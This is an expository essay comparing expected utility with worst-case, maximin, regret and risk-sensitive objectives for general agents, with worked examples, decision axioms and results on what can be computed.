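# Worst-case and expected utility as objectives for a general agent: what can be computed, and what each choice commits the agent to

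## What is an agent's objective, and where can the worst case enter it?

In decision theory, an agent is a person, firm or program that takes actions and receives observations in return. The results of its actions are uncertain, so it can choose how to behave but can't directly choose its future. It therefore needs an objective, a rule that ranks the ways it could behave by the futures that might follow. The usual objective is expected utility, which averages how good the possible futures are, weighted by their probabilities. A family of rival objectives uses a minimum where expected utility uses an average. Several of these are called "worst case", and they can lead to different decisions even about whether to take a simple bet.

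### Policies, models and returns

At each step, an agent takes an action and receives an observation, often with a reward, which is a number that scores the step. The history is the ordered record of all this so far. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every possible history. A model, or environment, is a hypothesis that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) sets up its general agents this way. Together, a policy and a model determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the model's probability for each observation.

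Most of the practical literature uses a narrower model, the Markov decision process. The world is always in one of a finite number of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. This restriction greatly affects what can be computed.

The return is the total reward over the agent's life, usually with later rewards discounted:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

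The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now. The return is random because the history that produces it is random (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

A utility function u assigns a number to a whole history. The return is one such function, so utility is the more general notion. For example, an agent might value having reached a certain place at least once, even if there is no obvious reward at each step. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, use this more general notion and drop the reward signal where they don't need it.

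With these pieces the expected-utility objective for a single model ν is short:

choose π to maximise E[u | π, ν] = Σ P(h | π, ν) · u(h)

The sum runs over all histories h, and an integral replaces it when histories are endless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) splits expected utility theory into a utility function, a probability function and an "aggregation norm", the rule that utilities are averaged using the probabilities as weights. A critic can object to any one of these and accept the other two.

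Usually the agent has more than one model in play. If it gives each model ν a weight w(ν), its credence that ν is the true one, the objective becomes an average of averages:

choose π to maximise Σ w(ν) · E[u | π, ν]

An expected-utility agent treats doubt about which model is right the same way as chance within a model. Averaging the models by their weights produces a single model, which Kim and Lee call the mixture environment, and the best policy for that model is also the best policy for the weighted collection.

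### Two places for a minimum

The weighted formula contains an average over outcomes, inside each model, and an average over models. A minimum can replace either one.

Put it over the outcomes and the result is the worst-outcome objective:

choose π to maximise min u(h), over every history h that can occur under π

Probabilities now matter only in determining whether an outcome is possible. An outcome with a chance of one in a billion counts as much as one with a chance of a half. When the agent has several models, an outcome is possible if any of them allows it, so the weights on the models don't matter either.

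Put the minimum over the models and the result is the worst-model objective:

choose π to maximise min E[u | π, ν], over every model ν in a set M

The agent still averages as usual within each model, but it lacks, or declines to use, weights across the models. Grand-Clément describes a common reading of this formula as a game in which the agent commits to a policy, and then an adversary, "Nature", picks the model from M in which that policy does worst. The adversary is a way to interpret the formula, and using the formula doesn't require believing that one exists.

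The names are a nuisance. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define both objectives as the "worst-case or minimax criterion", and tell them apart by a suffix: "under inherent uncertainty" for the minimum over outcomes, "under parameter uncertainty" for the minimum over models. Philosophers say maximin for the worst outcome and Γ-maximin, or maxmin expected utility, for the worst model. (Minimax regret, which protects the agent against falling far short of the best available choice, is a different rule again.)

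A policy's worst possible return can be far below its expected return, as in an example by Matthias Heger that García and Fernández reproduce. One policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ and a worst possible return of 44 + 2γ. For a second policy, both are 310 + 2γ. An expected-utility agent chooses the first policy, while a worst-case agent chooses the second, giving up one unit of expected return to raise its worst possible return by 266.

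The worst-model objective is the lowest expected utility over M, a set of probability distributions over outcomes. M is usually called a credal set when the agent treats its distributions as possible without weighting them. If M contains every distribution over the possible outcomes, including those that make one outcome certain, the lowest expected utility is the utility of the worst outcome, so the worst-model and worst-outcome objectives coincide. If M contains only one distribution, there is nothing to minimise over, and the worst-model objective is plain expected utility. Between these two cases, the result depends on how large M is.

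### A safe action and a gamble

A small example distinguishes the three objectives. An agent chooses once between a safe action, which yields a utility of 40 for certain, and a gamble, which yields 100 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The agent has two models of the gamble, H (for high) with p = 0.9 and L (for low) with p = 0.3.

If the agent gives H and L equal credence, its overall chance of winning the gamble is 0.6. The gamble's expected utility is then 60, which is higher than the safe action's 40. The worst-outcome objective ranks the safe action first because the gamble's worst outcome is 0. The worst-model objective also ranks the safe action first, because the gamble's expected utility is 30 under L, the worst model.

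The two cautious objectives are different, although they have agreed so far. The next example raises L from p = 0.3 to p = 0.5 and changes nothing else.

| Objective | Safe action | Gamble, L at p = 0.3 | Gamble, L at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal credence | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Worst outcome | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst model | 40 | 30 | 50 |

The worst-model agent now gambles, but the worst-outcome agent still refuses. It would refuse even if p were 0.999 under both models, because it could still lose.

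An expected-utility agent values the original gamble, with its two models, at 60, the same as a bet on a coin whose chance of winning is known to be exactly 0.6. The worst-model agent also values the coin bet at 60, but it values the original gamble at 30, so it accepts the coin bet and turns down the gamble.

The choice that maximizes expected utility depends on the weights. If w is the credence in H, with L back at 0.3, the gamble is worth 30 + 60w, which exceeds 40 whenever w is above one sixth. A Bayesian agent keeps such a weight for every model it considers, revises the weights by Bayes' rule after each observation, and plans with the resulting mixture. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as a theoretical agent of this kind, whose models are all the computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily.

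If a Bayesian agent starts with equal credence and sees the gamble lose once, its credence in H drops from a half to an eighth. The gamble is then worth 37.5, and the agent switches to the safe action. A win would have raised the credence to three quarters and the gamble's worth to 75. The worst-model agent has no weights to revise, so it needs some other rule for using evidence to shrink its set of models.

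One such rule builds the set directly from data. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, starts from the observed frequencies and admits every distribution within a certain distance of them. For k possible outcomes and n independent observations, the distance is

r = √[(k · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where δ is the chance the agent will tolerate that the true distribution lies outside the set. Suppose δ is 5% and the gamble has paid off 8 times in 10. Then r is about 0.47, the lowest admissible p is about 0.33, and the gamble is worth 33 in the worst model: the agent plays safe. After 80 wins in 100, r has shrunk to about 0.15, the lowest admissible p is about 0.65, and the agent gambles. The worst outcome is 0 in both cases, and no amount of data will change that.

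Caution can also enter through the utility function, without any minimum. Suppose utility is the square root of the payoff, so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The safe action then has a utility of about 6.3, while the original gamble, at a blended chance of 0.6, has an expected utility of 6, so an ordinary expected-utility agent plays safe. The worst-model choice changes too. With L at 0.5, the gamble's value in the worst model is 5, and the choice switches back to the safe action. Only the worst-outcome choice is unaffected, because a minimum over outcomes depends only on their order, which any increasing change of scale preserves. An agent that averages at any step needs a utility function that specifies how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better.

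### Four meanings of "tractable"

Whether an agent can follow an objective is a separate question from whether the objective is sensible. The word "tractable" can refer to at least four different properties here, and an objective can have one without having the next.

The weakest is that a best policy exists, and even this can fail in very simple settings. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with no discounting that gives a reward only once, when the agent first takes a certain action. The reward is 1 − 1/t if that happens at step t, so acting at step 10 earns 0.9 and acting at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing, so no policy is best, although many are nearly best. Discounting prevents this problem by limiting how much the distant future can contribute. For discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément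 proves that a best policy exists for the worst-model objective too, whatever the set of models. The proof doesn't show what form that policy takes, and it may have to depend on the entire history, whereas for a single known model the current state is enough.

A value or policy is computable if some program, given unlimited time, can find it. According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), an agent that knows its environment has a computable policy within any chosen margin ε of the best, provided that the discounting is computable and the environment never stops producing observations. The exactly best policy is only guaranteed to be "limit computable", which means that a program can keep revising its answer and will eventually settle on the right one, but there is no way to tell when it has settled. The guarantee is weaker because of ties. If two actions have exactly equal values, no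 approximation, however fine, can establish whether one is better, but an agent that only needs to be within ε of the best can pick either.

An optimal policy is harder to compute when the agent does not know its environment. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that no program computes an optimal policy for AIXI. For some choices of the universal machine that runs AIXI's hypotheses, even a policy within a fixed margin of the optimum is uncomputable.

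Dynamic programming efficiently finds the best policy for a known Markov decision process by working backwards from the last step and solving each state once. When there is no last step, a variant called value iteration starts from a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly replaces each guess with the best available sum of immediate reward and discounted value of what follows. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor γ. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a starting guess of zero, Grand-Clément's bound gives at most 70 sweeps to get every value within 0.01 when γ = 0.9, and at most 922 when γ = 0.99. The computation per sweep grows in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is manageable for thousands of states.

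A general agent has no such table of states to sweep through, because its history grows with every step and so never repeats. With only two actions and two observations, there are about 1.1 trillion histories of length 20. Even where there are states, taking a minimum over models can stop the shortcut from working. Grand-Clément recovers efficient algorithms for rectangular uncertainty sets, where the worst case can be chosen separately for each state, or for each state and action.

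Finally, someone can prove things about the objective or about an agent that follows it. Simeone's data-driven set, for example, is appealing because of a theorem. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the worst-model value the agent calculates exceeds the true expected utility of its chosen action with probability at most δ. The plain average of past payoffs has no such guarantee, and in large samples it overstates the true expected utility of a given action about half the time.

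A proof-based agent makes a change, typically to its own program, only after it has derived from its axioms that the change will raise its utility. The standard example is the Gödel machine. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) uses expected future reward as the default utility but notes that worst-case performance could replace it. A proof-based agent must pass over any improvement that it cannot prove to be one, even if it has unlimited computing power.

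## Which decision rules compete with expected utility, and what does each give up?

The standard arguments for expected utility are theorems about preferences. Each starts from a few conditions, called axioms, that a rational agent's preferences supposedly meet, and shows that any agent meeting them all behaves as if it were maximising an expected utility. Anyone who favours another rule must therefore reject at least one axiom. *On rereading Savage* (2021) reports that the statistician Dennis Lindley thought critics had a duty to say which.

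### The axioms

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known axioms for choosing between lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
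- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in its ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions, whatever C is.

An agent that satisfies all four axioms ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Its preferences determine that function except for the choice of zero and unit, as with a temperature scale.

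Most rivals to expected utility reject independence, the axiom that an agent's preference between A and B shouldn't change when both are mixed with the same chance of C. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent its choice of A or B on heads, and C on tails. The choice only matters on heads, so C seems to be no reason to change it. An agent that ranks options by their worst outcome violates the axiom anyway. Let A be a sure 50, B a sure 40 and C a sure 0. The agent prefers A to B, but with the coin toss both choices have a worst outcome of 0, so it is indifferent between them. It also violates continuity. The agent ranks a sure 40 between a sure 100 and a sure 0, so continuity requires some mixture of 100 and 0 to be as good as the 40, but every such mixture has a worst outcome of 0.

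Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms don't require known probabilities. His agent chooses between acts, each of which has a definite outcome in every possible state of the world. If its preferences satisfy the axioms, they determine a single probability function and a utility function. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same results outside some event, the preference between them depends only on their results within it. For example, if two picnic plans turn out identically when it rains, the agent should compare them by what happens when it stays dry, whether the rainy result is a ruined lunch or a pleasant afternoon indoors. Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, describes another of Savage's axioms, under which the agent's preference for betting on one event over another doesn't depend on the size of the stakes, so its bets reveal which event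 it thinks more probable.

These axioms require only consistency. *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017) gives the example of a roulette player who feels lucky and bets accordingly. The player's probabilities are wrong, but the bets can satisfy every axiom. Savage valued consistency as a way to test gut feelings. When the economist Maurice Allais showed him that some of his own answers violated the axioms, Savage revised them. But such checking is possible only in what Savage called a small world, where the agent can work through the implications of everything it might later learn. He thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else.

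Savage intended his theorem for small worlds, where an agent can list every relevant state in advance. A general agent's situation is very different, so the theorem is weaker support for giving it an expected-utility objective than people often suppose. This does little to favor the rival rules, though, because they also need a list of states or models, and an agent can't guard against a worst case that is missing from its list.

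### Four rules for choosing without probabilities

An agent may know its options, the possible states and the utility of each option in each state, but have no probabilities for the states. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2018) give the example of a delivery robot that has fallen down the stairs with 1,000 cupcakes. Depending on the height of the stairs, either one cupcake is broken, which the client will tolerate, or ten are, which the client won't. Carrying on is worth 10,000 if one is broken and −10,000 if ten are. Stopping to check is worth 5,001 or −4,999 in the same two cases, and going back for new cupcakes is worth 0 in both. If the cases are equally likely, checking has the highest expected utility. If the probability of ten broken cupcakes is 51%, going back is best, and if the probability of one broken cupcake is 51%,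 carrying on is best. Halpern and Leung ask what would make any of these the right choice.

A Bayesian can reply that the choice hardly matters near the tipping point. If the robot is 51% confident that ten cupcakes are broken, checking instead of going back loses 99 units in expectation, with 10,000 at stake. That reply is fair for a robot whose credence is close to a half, but it doesn't help one that has no idea what its credence should be.

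Four rules for such cases were in circulation by the early 1950s. Write u(f, s) for the utility of option f in state s.

- Maximin, from Abraham Wald: choose the option with the highest minimum of u(f, s) over the states.
- The Hurwicz rule, from Leonid Hurwicz: fix a number α between 0 and 1, and choose the option with the highest value of α × (its worst utility) + (1 − α) × (its best utility).
- Minimax regret, from Savage: the regret of f in state s is the utility of the best available option in s, minus u(f, s). Choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.
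- Equal weighting, which goes back to Laplace: treat the states as equally probable and maximise expected utility.

All four rules apply to the earlier choice between a safe action and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing, with the two models as the states. The safe action is worth 40 under both models, while the gamble is worth 90 under H and 30 under L. Maximin is then the same as the worst-model objective.

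| Rule | Safe action | Gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 40 | 30 | Safe action |
| Hurwicz, α = ½ | 40 | 60 | Gamble |
| Minimax regret (lower is better) | 50 | 10 | Gamble |
| Equal weighting | 40 | 60 | Gamble |

Each regret figure is the difference between the two options' expected utilities under one model. Playing safe has a regret of 50 if H is true, and gambling has a regret of 10 if L is true. Halpern and Leung use a slightly different benchmark, the option that turns out best once the gamble's outcome is known. This raises the regrets to 54 for playing safe and 28 for gambling, but the choice is the same. The Hurwicz agent scores the gamble at 90 − 60α, so it plays safe only if α is above five sixths.

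Minimax regret is a real alternative to expected utility only when the agent has several models and no weights for them. With a single probability distribution, minimising expected regret ranks options the same way as maximising expected utility, because each option's regret is the same benchmark minus its utility.

### Milnor's comparison

The mathematician John Milnor compared such rules by the axioms they satisfy, first in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *Games Against Nature* (1951), and then in a 1954 book chapter. All four rules rank all the options transitively, give the same ranking however the states are labelled, and rank one option above another if it is better in every state. They differ on four other conditions.

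| Condition | Maximin | Hurwicz, α < 1 | Minimax regret | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option doesn't reorder the others | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| Splitting a state into two identical ones changes nothing | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Breaks |
| A bonus in one state, whatever the agent does, changes nothing | Breaks | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |
| Tossing a coin between two equally good options is no worse than either | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps | Keeps |

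The bonus condition led some people from maximin to regret. Luce and Raiffa (1957) explain in *Individual Decision Making under Uncertainty* that if an agent receives $10 whenever a certain state obtains, regardless of its choice, the money should have no bearing on what it chooses. Yet such a bonus can change a maximin agent's choice. Suppose every option earns an extra 60 under L. The safe action is now worth 40 under H and 100 under L, and the gamble is worth 90 either way. The safe action's worst case is now 40, so the agent switches to the gamble. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, notes that Hurwicz's rule has the same fault. The bonus doesn't change regrets, because it raises the best payoff in that state by as much as it raises each option's payoff.

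Under equal weighting, the ranking of options can depend on how the states are divided. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, compares an option worth 8 in one state and 2 in another with an option worth 1 and 7 in those states. Their averages are 5 and 4. Splitting the second state in two changes the averages to 4 and 5, so the ranking reverses although nothing about the world has changed. Likewise, if someone divides L into six versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail, H gets a weight of one seventh, the gamble's value falls to about 38.6, and the agent switches to the safe action.

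Many people have taken this as a decisive objection to equal weighting. Gustafsson argues that the objection would rule out every plausible rule, because all of them must be sensitive to splitting. With two states and no reason to think either more likely, an option worth (2, 1) is as good as one worth (1, 2). If splitting the second state changes nothing, then (2, 1, 1) is as good as (1, 2, 2). But (1, 2, 2) is also as good as (2, 2, 1), since they differ only in which state gets the 1. So (2, 1, 1) must be as good as (2, 2, 1), even though (2, 2, 1) is better in the middle state and equal in the others. The argument also requires transitivity and that adding an option never changes how the others are ranked.

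Maximin and Hurwicz agents accept that last equality, because they give no weight to an improvement in a state that is neither the best nor the worst. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how Hurwicz used much the same steps to argue for his approach. If relabelling and splitting states make no difference, and an option gets better whenever its result improves in every state, then only its best and worst results can matter. With 100 states, an option that pays 1 in 99 of them and 0 in the other is therefore no better than one that pays 1 in a single state and 0 in the rest. Critics find this absurd. Luce and Raiffa point out that Hurwicz could reply that these critics implicitly assume the 99 states are together more likely than the one, which a completely ignorant agent can't assume.

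The coin-toss condition narrows Hurwicz's rule down to maximin. Take two bets that pay 1 in different states, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Each has a Hurwicz score of 1 − α. A fair coin toss between them is worth (½, ½, 0), which scores half as much, so unless α = 1, which makes the rule maximin, the agent prefers either bet to the toss. That preference is hard to defend, since the toss always ends in one of two bets the agent likes equally.

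*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that this derivation of maximin assumes that the same payoffs are possible in every state. Consider a firm that can earn only 0 or 1 in a recession, and 10, 20 or 25 in a boom. If the firm ignored the recession and maximised its worst payoff across the boom states, it would still satisfy all of Milnor's axioms for maximin. The derivation works again if the ranges of payoffs in different states overlap and the firm's preferences also satisfy a weak form of independence.

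### Regret and the menu

An agent that minimises its maximum regret can switch from one option to another when a third is added, even if it doesn't choose the third. In the safe-or-gamble example, the third option could be a counter-bet worth 0 under H and 95 under L.

| Option | Regret under H | Regret under L | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Gamble | 0 | 65 | 65 |
| Counter-bet | 90 | 0 | 90 |

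Adding the counter-bet makes the agent switch from the gamble to the safe action. The counter-bet has the highest maximum regret of the three, so the agent never takes it, but its availability increases the regret of gambling if L is true. Under the other rules, the order of the safe action and the gamble doesn't change.

The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious objection in 1954. Comparing options two at a time would restore the gamble as the choice in this example, but it fails in general. Luce and Raiffa give a case with three acts in which each one loses to one of the others, so the agent has no best choice.

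Minimax regret depends on the menu only in a limited way. It satisfies an axiom, which Halpern and Leung use to prove their results, that adding an option never affects the choice among existing options if, in each state, one of them is at least as good as the new one. The counter-bet mattered because it was the best option under L. Menu dependence is therefore a small problem for an agent that already compares every possible policy, since its list includes the best policy for each model. The problem remains when new opportunities can arise, because someone who can make the agent offers could steer it with ones they know it will decline.

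Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, uses such reversals to identify when an agent perceives ambiguity, meaning uncertainty that it can't reduce to a single probability distribution. This may be a good way to interpret a regret-minimising agent, but it doesn't justify building one.

### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence against the sure-thing principle comes from choices that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. In the version from Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an urn holds 300 balls, of which 100 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball at random, and each bet pays £1,000 or nothing.

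| Bet | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1,000 | £0 | £0 |
| B | £0 | £1,000 | £0 |
| C | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| D | £0 | £1,000 | £1,000 |

Many people prefer A to B and D to C. If they were maximising expected utility, preferring A would mean they thought red more likely than green. Preferring D would mean they thought "green or blue" more likely than "red or blue", and therefore green more likely than red, so no probabilities fit both preferences. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since C and D are A and B with a prize added for blue.

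The worst-model objective can produce these preferences. If the set of models includes every possible number of green balls and the prize has a utility of 1, then A is worth a third and B is worth 0, because there may be no green balls. D is worth two thirds in every model, while C is worth only a third, because there may be no blue balls. Minimax regret can't produce these preferences. C and D give the same prize for blue, so it cancels out when regret is calculated, and the agent faces the same comparison between C and D as between A and B.

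It's less clear what the choices show about rationality. Schwarz suggests that people might value known odds, perhaps because known odds save them from having to make an estimate. If so, winning £1,000 on bet A isn't quite the same outcome as winning it on bet C, and the preferences are compatible with expected utility. The aversion to unknown odds also isn't universal. Hill notes that people tend to bet on the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two, which an agent that always assumes the worst about the urn would not do.

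In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler worked out which axioms lead to the worst-model objective. They kept completeness, transitivity, continuity, and the requirement that an option at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall. They replaced full independence with two weaker conditions. The first is ambiguity aversion, which means that an agent indifferent between two options likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The second is certainty-independence, which is independence restricted to the case where C, the option mixed in, has the same value in every state.

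An urn of black and white balls shows why the restriction is needed. Suppose the agent's models put the chance of black anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. A bet on black that pays 1 is worth 0.3 in the worst model, so the agent prefers a sure 0.4. Suppose each option is then mixed half and half with a bet on white that also pays 1. Half a bet on black and half a bet on white pays 0.5 whatever happens, while half of the sure 0.4 and half a bet on white is worth 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 in the worst model. The preference reverses because the bet on white cancels the uncertainty in the bet on black, and full independence forbids this reversal. Mixing in a fixed payoff cancels no uncertainty and adds the same amount to both options, so the preference stays the same.

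Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent satisfies their axioms if and only if it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions. The agent's preferences also determine the set, provided that the set is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and all mixtures of its members.

An agent can also keep the sure-thing principle and give up completeness. It then prefers one option to another only when that option is better under every model in its set. Few people object to these preferences, but the agent may have too few of them. It has no preference between the safe action and the gamble, because one is better under H and the other under L. Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024), in *Regret-Based Budgeted Decision Rules under Severe Uncertainty*, point out that such a rule can fail to eliminate any options, and they use regret to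 reduce the menu to a fixed number. An agent that must act still needs a way to choose among the remaining options.

Hill says the main dispute today is about decisions over time, because agents that depart from expected utility can reverse their own plans when they learn something new.

### Who chooses the set?

In a 1975 critique of John Rawls's theory of justice, John Harsanyi objected that maximin makes decisions depend on the worst possible outcome, however unlikely it is. Suppose someone in New York can choose between a dull job there and a much better one in Chicago that requires a flight. Because the plane might crash, maximin favours the dull job, no matter how safe flying is. Luce and Raiffa had already reported a numerical version. Maximin favours an option worth 1 in both states over one worth 0 in one state and 100 in the other, even if the 1 shrinks to 0.00001 and the 100 grows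 to a million. That might make sense against an opponent who picks the state out of malice, but nature is not such an opponent.

Defenders of the worst-model objective can reply that this objection applies to a different rule, because their agent still averages over outcomes within each model. Suppose the good job is worth 100, the dull one 40 and a crash −10,000. If every model in the set puts the chance of a crash at one in a million or less, the good job is worth about 99.99 in the worst model, and the agent gets on the plane. On this view, any excess caution comes from a badly chosen set of models, not from the rule.

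I think this reply succeeds against Harsanyi's example, but it leaves a lot resting on the set.

If we add one model that puts the chance of a crash at 1%, the good job is worth −1 in the worst model, so the agent stays at home. The model's implausibility makes no difference, because a model is either in the set or out of it. The choice no longer depends on the most remote possibility, but it can still depend on the least plausible model in the set. Halpern and Leung make a related complaint about the set's sharp boundary, asking why an agent that takes a chance of 0.01 seriously should rule out one slightly higher.

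One proposal is to admit every model that the evidence doesn't exclude. For an urn about which the agent knows nothing, that means every chance of black from 0 to 1. Hill observes that the agent would then rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones than from the unknown urn, which seems far too cautious. Narrowing the range to between 0.4 and 0.6 fixes this, but the narrower range is hard to justify. The agent might have further information or just be more willing to live with uncertainty, and its choices don't reveal which. For two agents with the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its set of models contains the other's, so the set reflects taste as well as belief. This matters whenever different people supply the beliefs and the tastes. In climate policy, for example, scientists are supposed to provide the facts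 and the public the values, but the scientists' set of models may already reflect some of their own caution.

Many economists avoid the question by using Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem to infer the set of priors from the agent's preferences. This works for describing a person who already has preferences, but not for designing an agent, because the designer has to supply the set before there are any choices to observe.

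Data can partly determine the set of models, as in Simeone's statistical set, but the set's size also depends on δ, the tolerated chance that it excludes the true model, which someone has to choose. After 8 wins in 10, the agent played safe with δ at 5%. With δ at 20%, the same data make the gamble worth about 41 in the worst model, and the agent gambles.

Hill prefers to make the set of probabilities depend on the stakes. The agent has a nested family of sets, with the larger ones holding the judgements in which it is more confident, and it uses a larger set when more is at stake. For small stakes it might consider chances of winning between 0.5 and 0.7, which makes the gamble worth at least 50, so it gambles. With every payoff a thousand times larger, it might widen the range to between 0.3 and 0.9 and play safe. This approach gives up Savage's axiom that the size of the stakes doesn't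 affect which event the agent would rather bet on. In return, it separates belief from taste, because the family of sets represents what the agent believes and the rule that matches sets to stakes represents its caution. A designer still has to choose that rule, but can defend it openly as a value judgement.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji separated belief from caution differently in 2005. Their agent assigns a probability to each model, applies a curved function φ to the expected utility under each, and averages the results using those probabilities. If H and L are equally probable and φ is the square root, the gamble is as good as a certain utility of 56, so the agent accepts it. With the more sharply curved φ(x) = −e^(−x/10), the gamble is worth only about 37, and the agent chooses the safe option. The probabilities represent the agent's beliefs and φ represents its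 caution, and an implausible model gets little weight unless φ is very sharply curved. But the agent needs a probability for every model, which the set of models was meant to avoid.

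## When the probabilities are known, which attitudes to risk can be planned for exactly?

An agent that trusts a single model knows how likely each result of its actions is, but it still needs an attitude to risk. It can maximize the expected return, maximize the worst possible return, or choose something in between, such as giving bad returns extra weight. People often want an attitude in between, but for most of these, dynamic programming can produce the wrong policy.

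### Why planning backwards works for an average

Take a Markov decision process that lasts a fixed number of steps, with no discounting. Let Qₜ(s, a) be the expected return from step t onwards if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives this value in terms of the next step:

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′)

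The sum runs over the next states s′, and the maximum over the next actions a′. After the last step no reward remains, so Q is zero. The agent computes Q for the final step, then for the one before it, and so on back to the start, noting the best action in each state at each step. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, this takes about 2,000 multiplications, whereas checking the policies one at a time would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ of them.

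This shortcut is safe only if the best action in a state doesn't depend on how much reward the agent has already collected, or on what would have happened if it had reached a different state. Expected return meets both conditions. If the agent has already collected a reward of 25, every action's expected total goes up by 25, so the ranking of actions stays the same. If the agent had a 30% chance of reaching this state, the state adds 0.3 times its value to the overall average, and the other 70% adds a fixed amount whatever the agent does here.

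### Two ways to give bad returns more weight

The exponential utility of a random return R, also called its entropic risk, is

U(R) = (1/λ) · log E[exp(λR)]

A negative λ makes the agent risk-averse and a positive λ makes it risk-seeking. As λ approaches zero, U(R) approaches the expected return, and as λ goes to minus infinity, it approaches the worst outcome. The logarithm and the division by λ only convert the result into units of reward. A risk-averse agent of this kind still maximises expected utility, with −exp(λR) as its utility function.

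García and Fernández show that when λ is small, U(R) is roughly the mean return plus λ/2 times the variance. The formula is exact when returns are normally distributed.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean of the worst fraction α of returns. At α = 1 it is the expected return, and as α shrinks toward 0 it approaches the worst outcome. Value at risk is the α-quantile of returns, which is the return at the upper edge of that worst fraction. Both are common in finance.

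The earlier choice between a safe 40 and a gamble on 100 or nothing shows how they behave when the chance of winning is known to be 0.9.

| Objective | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 90 | Gamble |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.05 | 44.9 | Gamble |
| Exponential utility, λ = −0.06 | 38.0 | Safe action |
| CVaR, α = ¼ | 60 | Gamble |
| CVaR, α = 1/10 | 0 | Safe action |
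| Worst outcome | 0 | Safe action |

The CVaR agent switches at α = 1/6, where the worst sixth of returns contains enough wins to average exactly 40. The exponential agent switches at a λ of about −0.057, which is much harder to interpret. The mean-and-variance approximation doesn't help, because it is close at λ = −0.01 (85.5, against the exact 84.1) but far too high at λ = −0.05 (67.5).

Exponential utility also depends on the units of reward. At λ = −0.05, the gamble is worth at most about 46, however large the prize. If every payoff were ten times larger, the agent would therefore turn down a 90% chance of 1,000 for a sure 400, although it took the original gamble. A CVaR agent's choice would stay the same. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025) say in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* that practitioners often prefer quantile-based measures for reasons like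 these.

### What dynamic programming can optimise

Some learning methods keep the whole probability distribution of returns for each state and action instead of just the average. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) prove in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* that this extra information does not let an agent plan for CVaR or for arbitrary features of the distribution.

An idealised algorithm could work backwards with complete return distributions, keeping in each state the action whose distribution scores highest on the chosen objective. For problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous objectives that this algorithm always optimises are the expected return, the exponential utilities, and rescalings of these that preserve their rankings. An objective is continuous if a slight change to the distribution can only change its value slightly. Ordinary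 dynamic programming can already optimise all of these objectives, so storing the complete distributions doesn't add any.

The proof rests on two properties that an objective must have, which correspond to the two tests that expected return passed.

- Independence: if one return distribution is better than another, mixing both with the same third distribution doesn't reverse the order.
- Translation: if one return distribution is better than another, adding the same amount to every return doesn't reverse the order.

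Independence is one of the axioms for expected utility, where it is a condition on rational preferences. Here an agent needs it to compute a plan, because chance mixes the branches of the future together but the algorithm plans for each branch separately.

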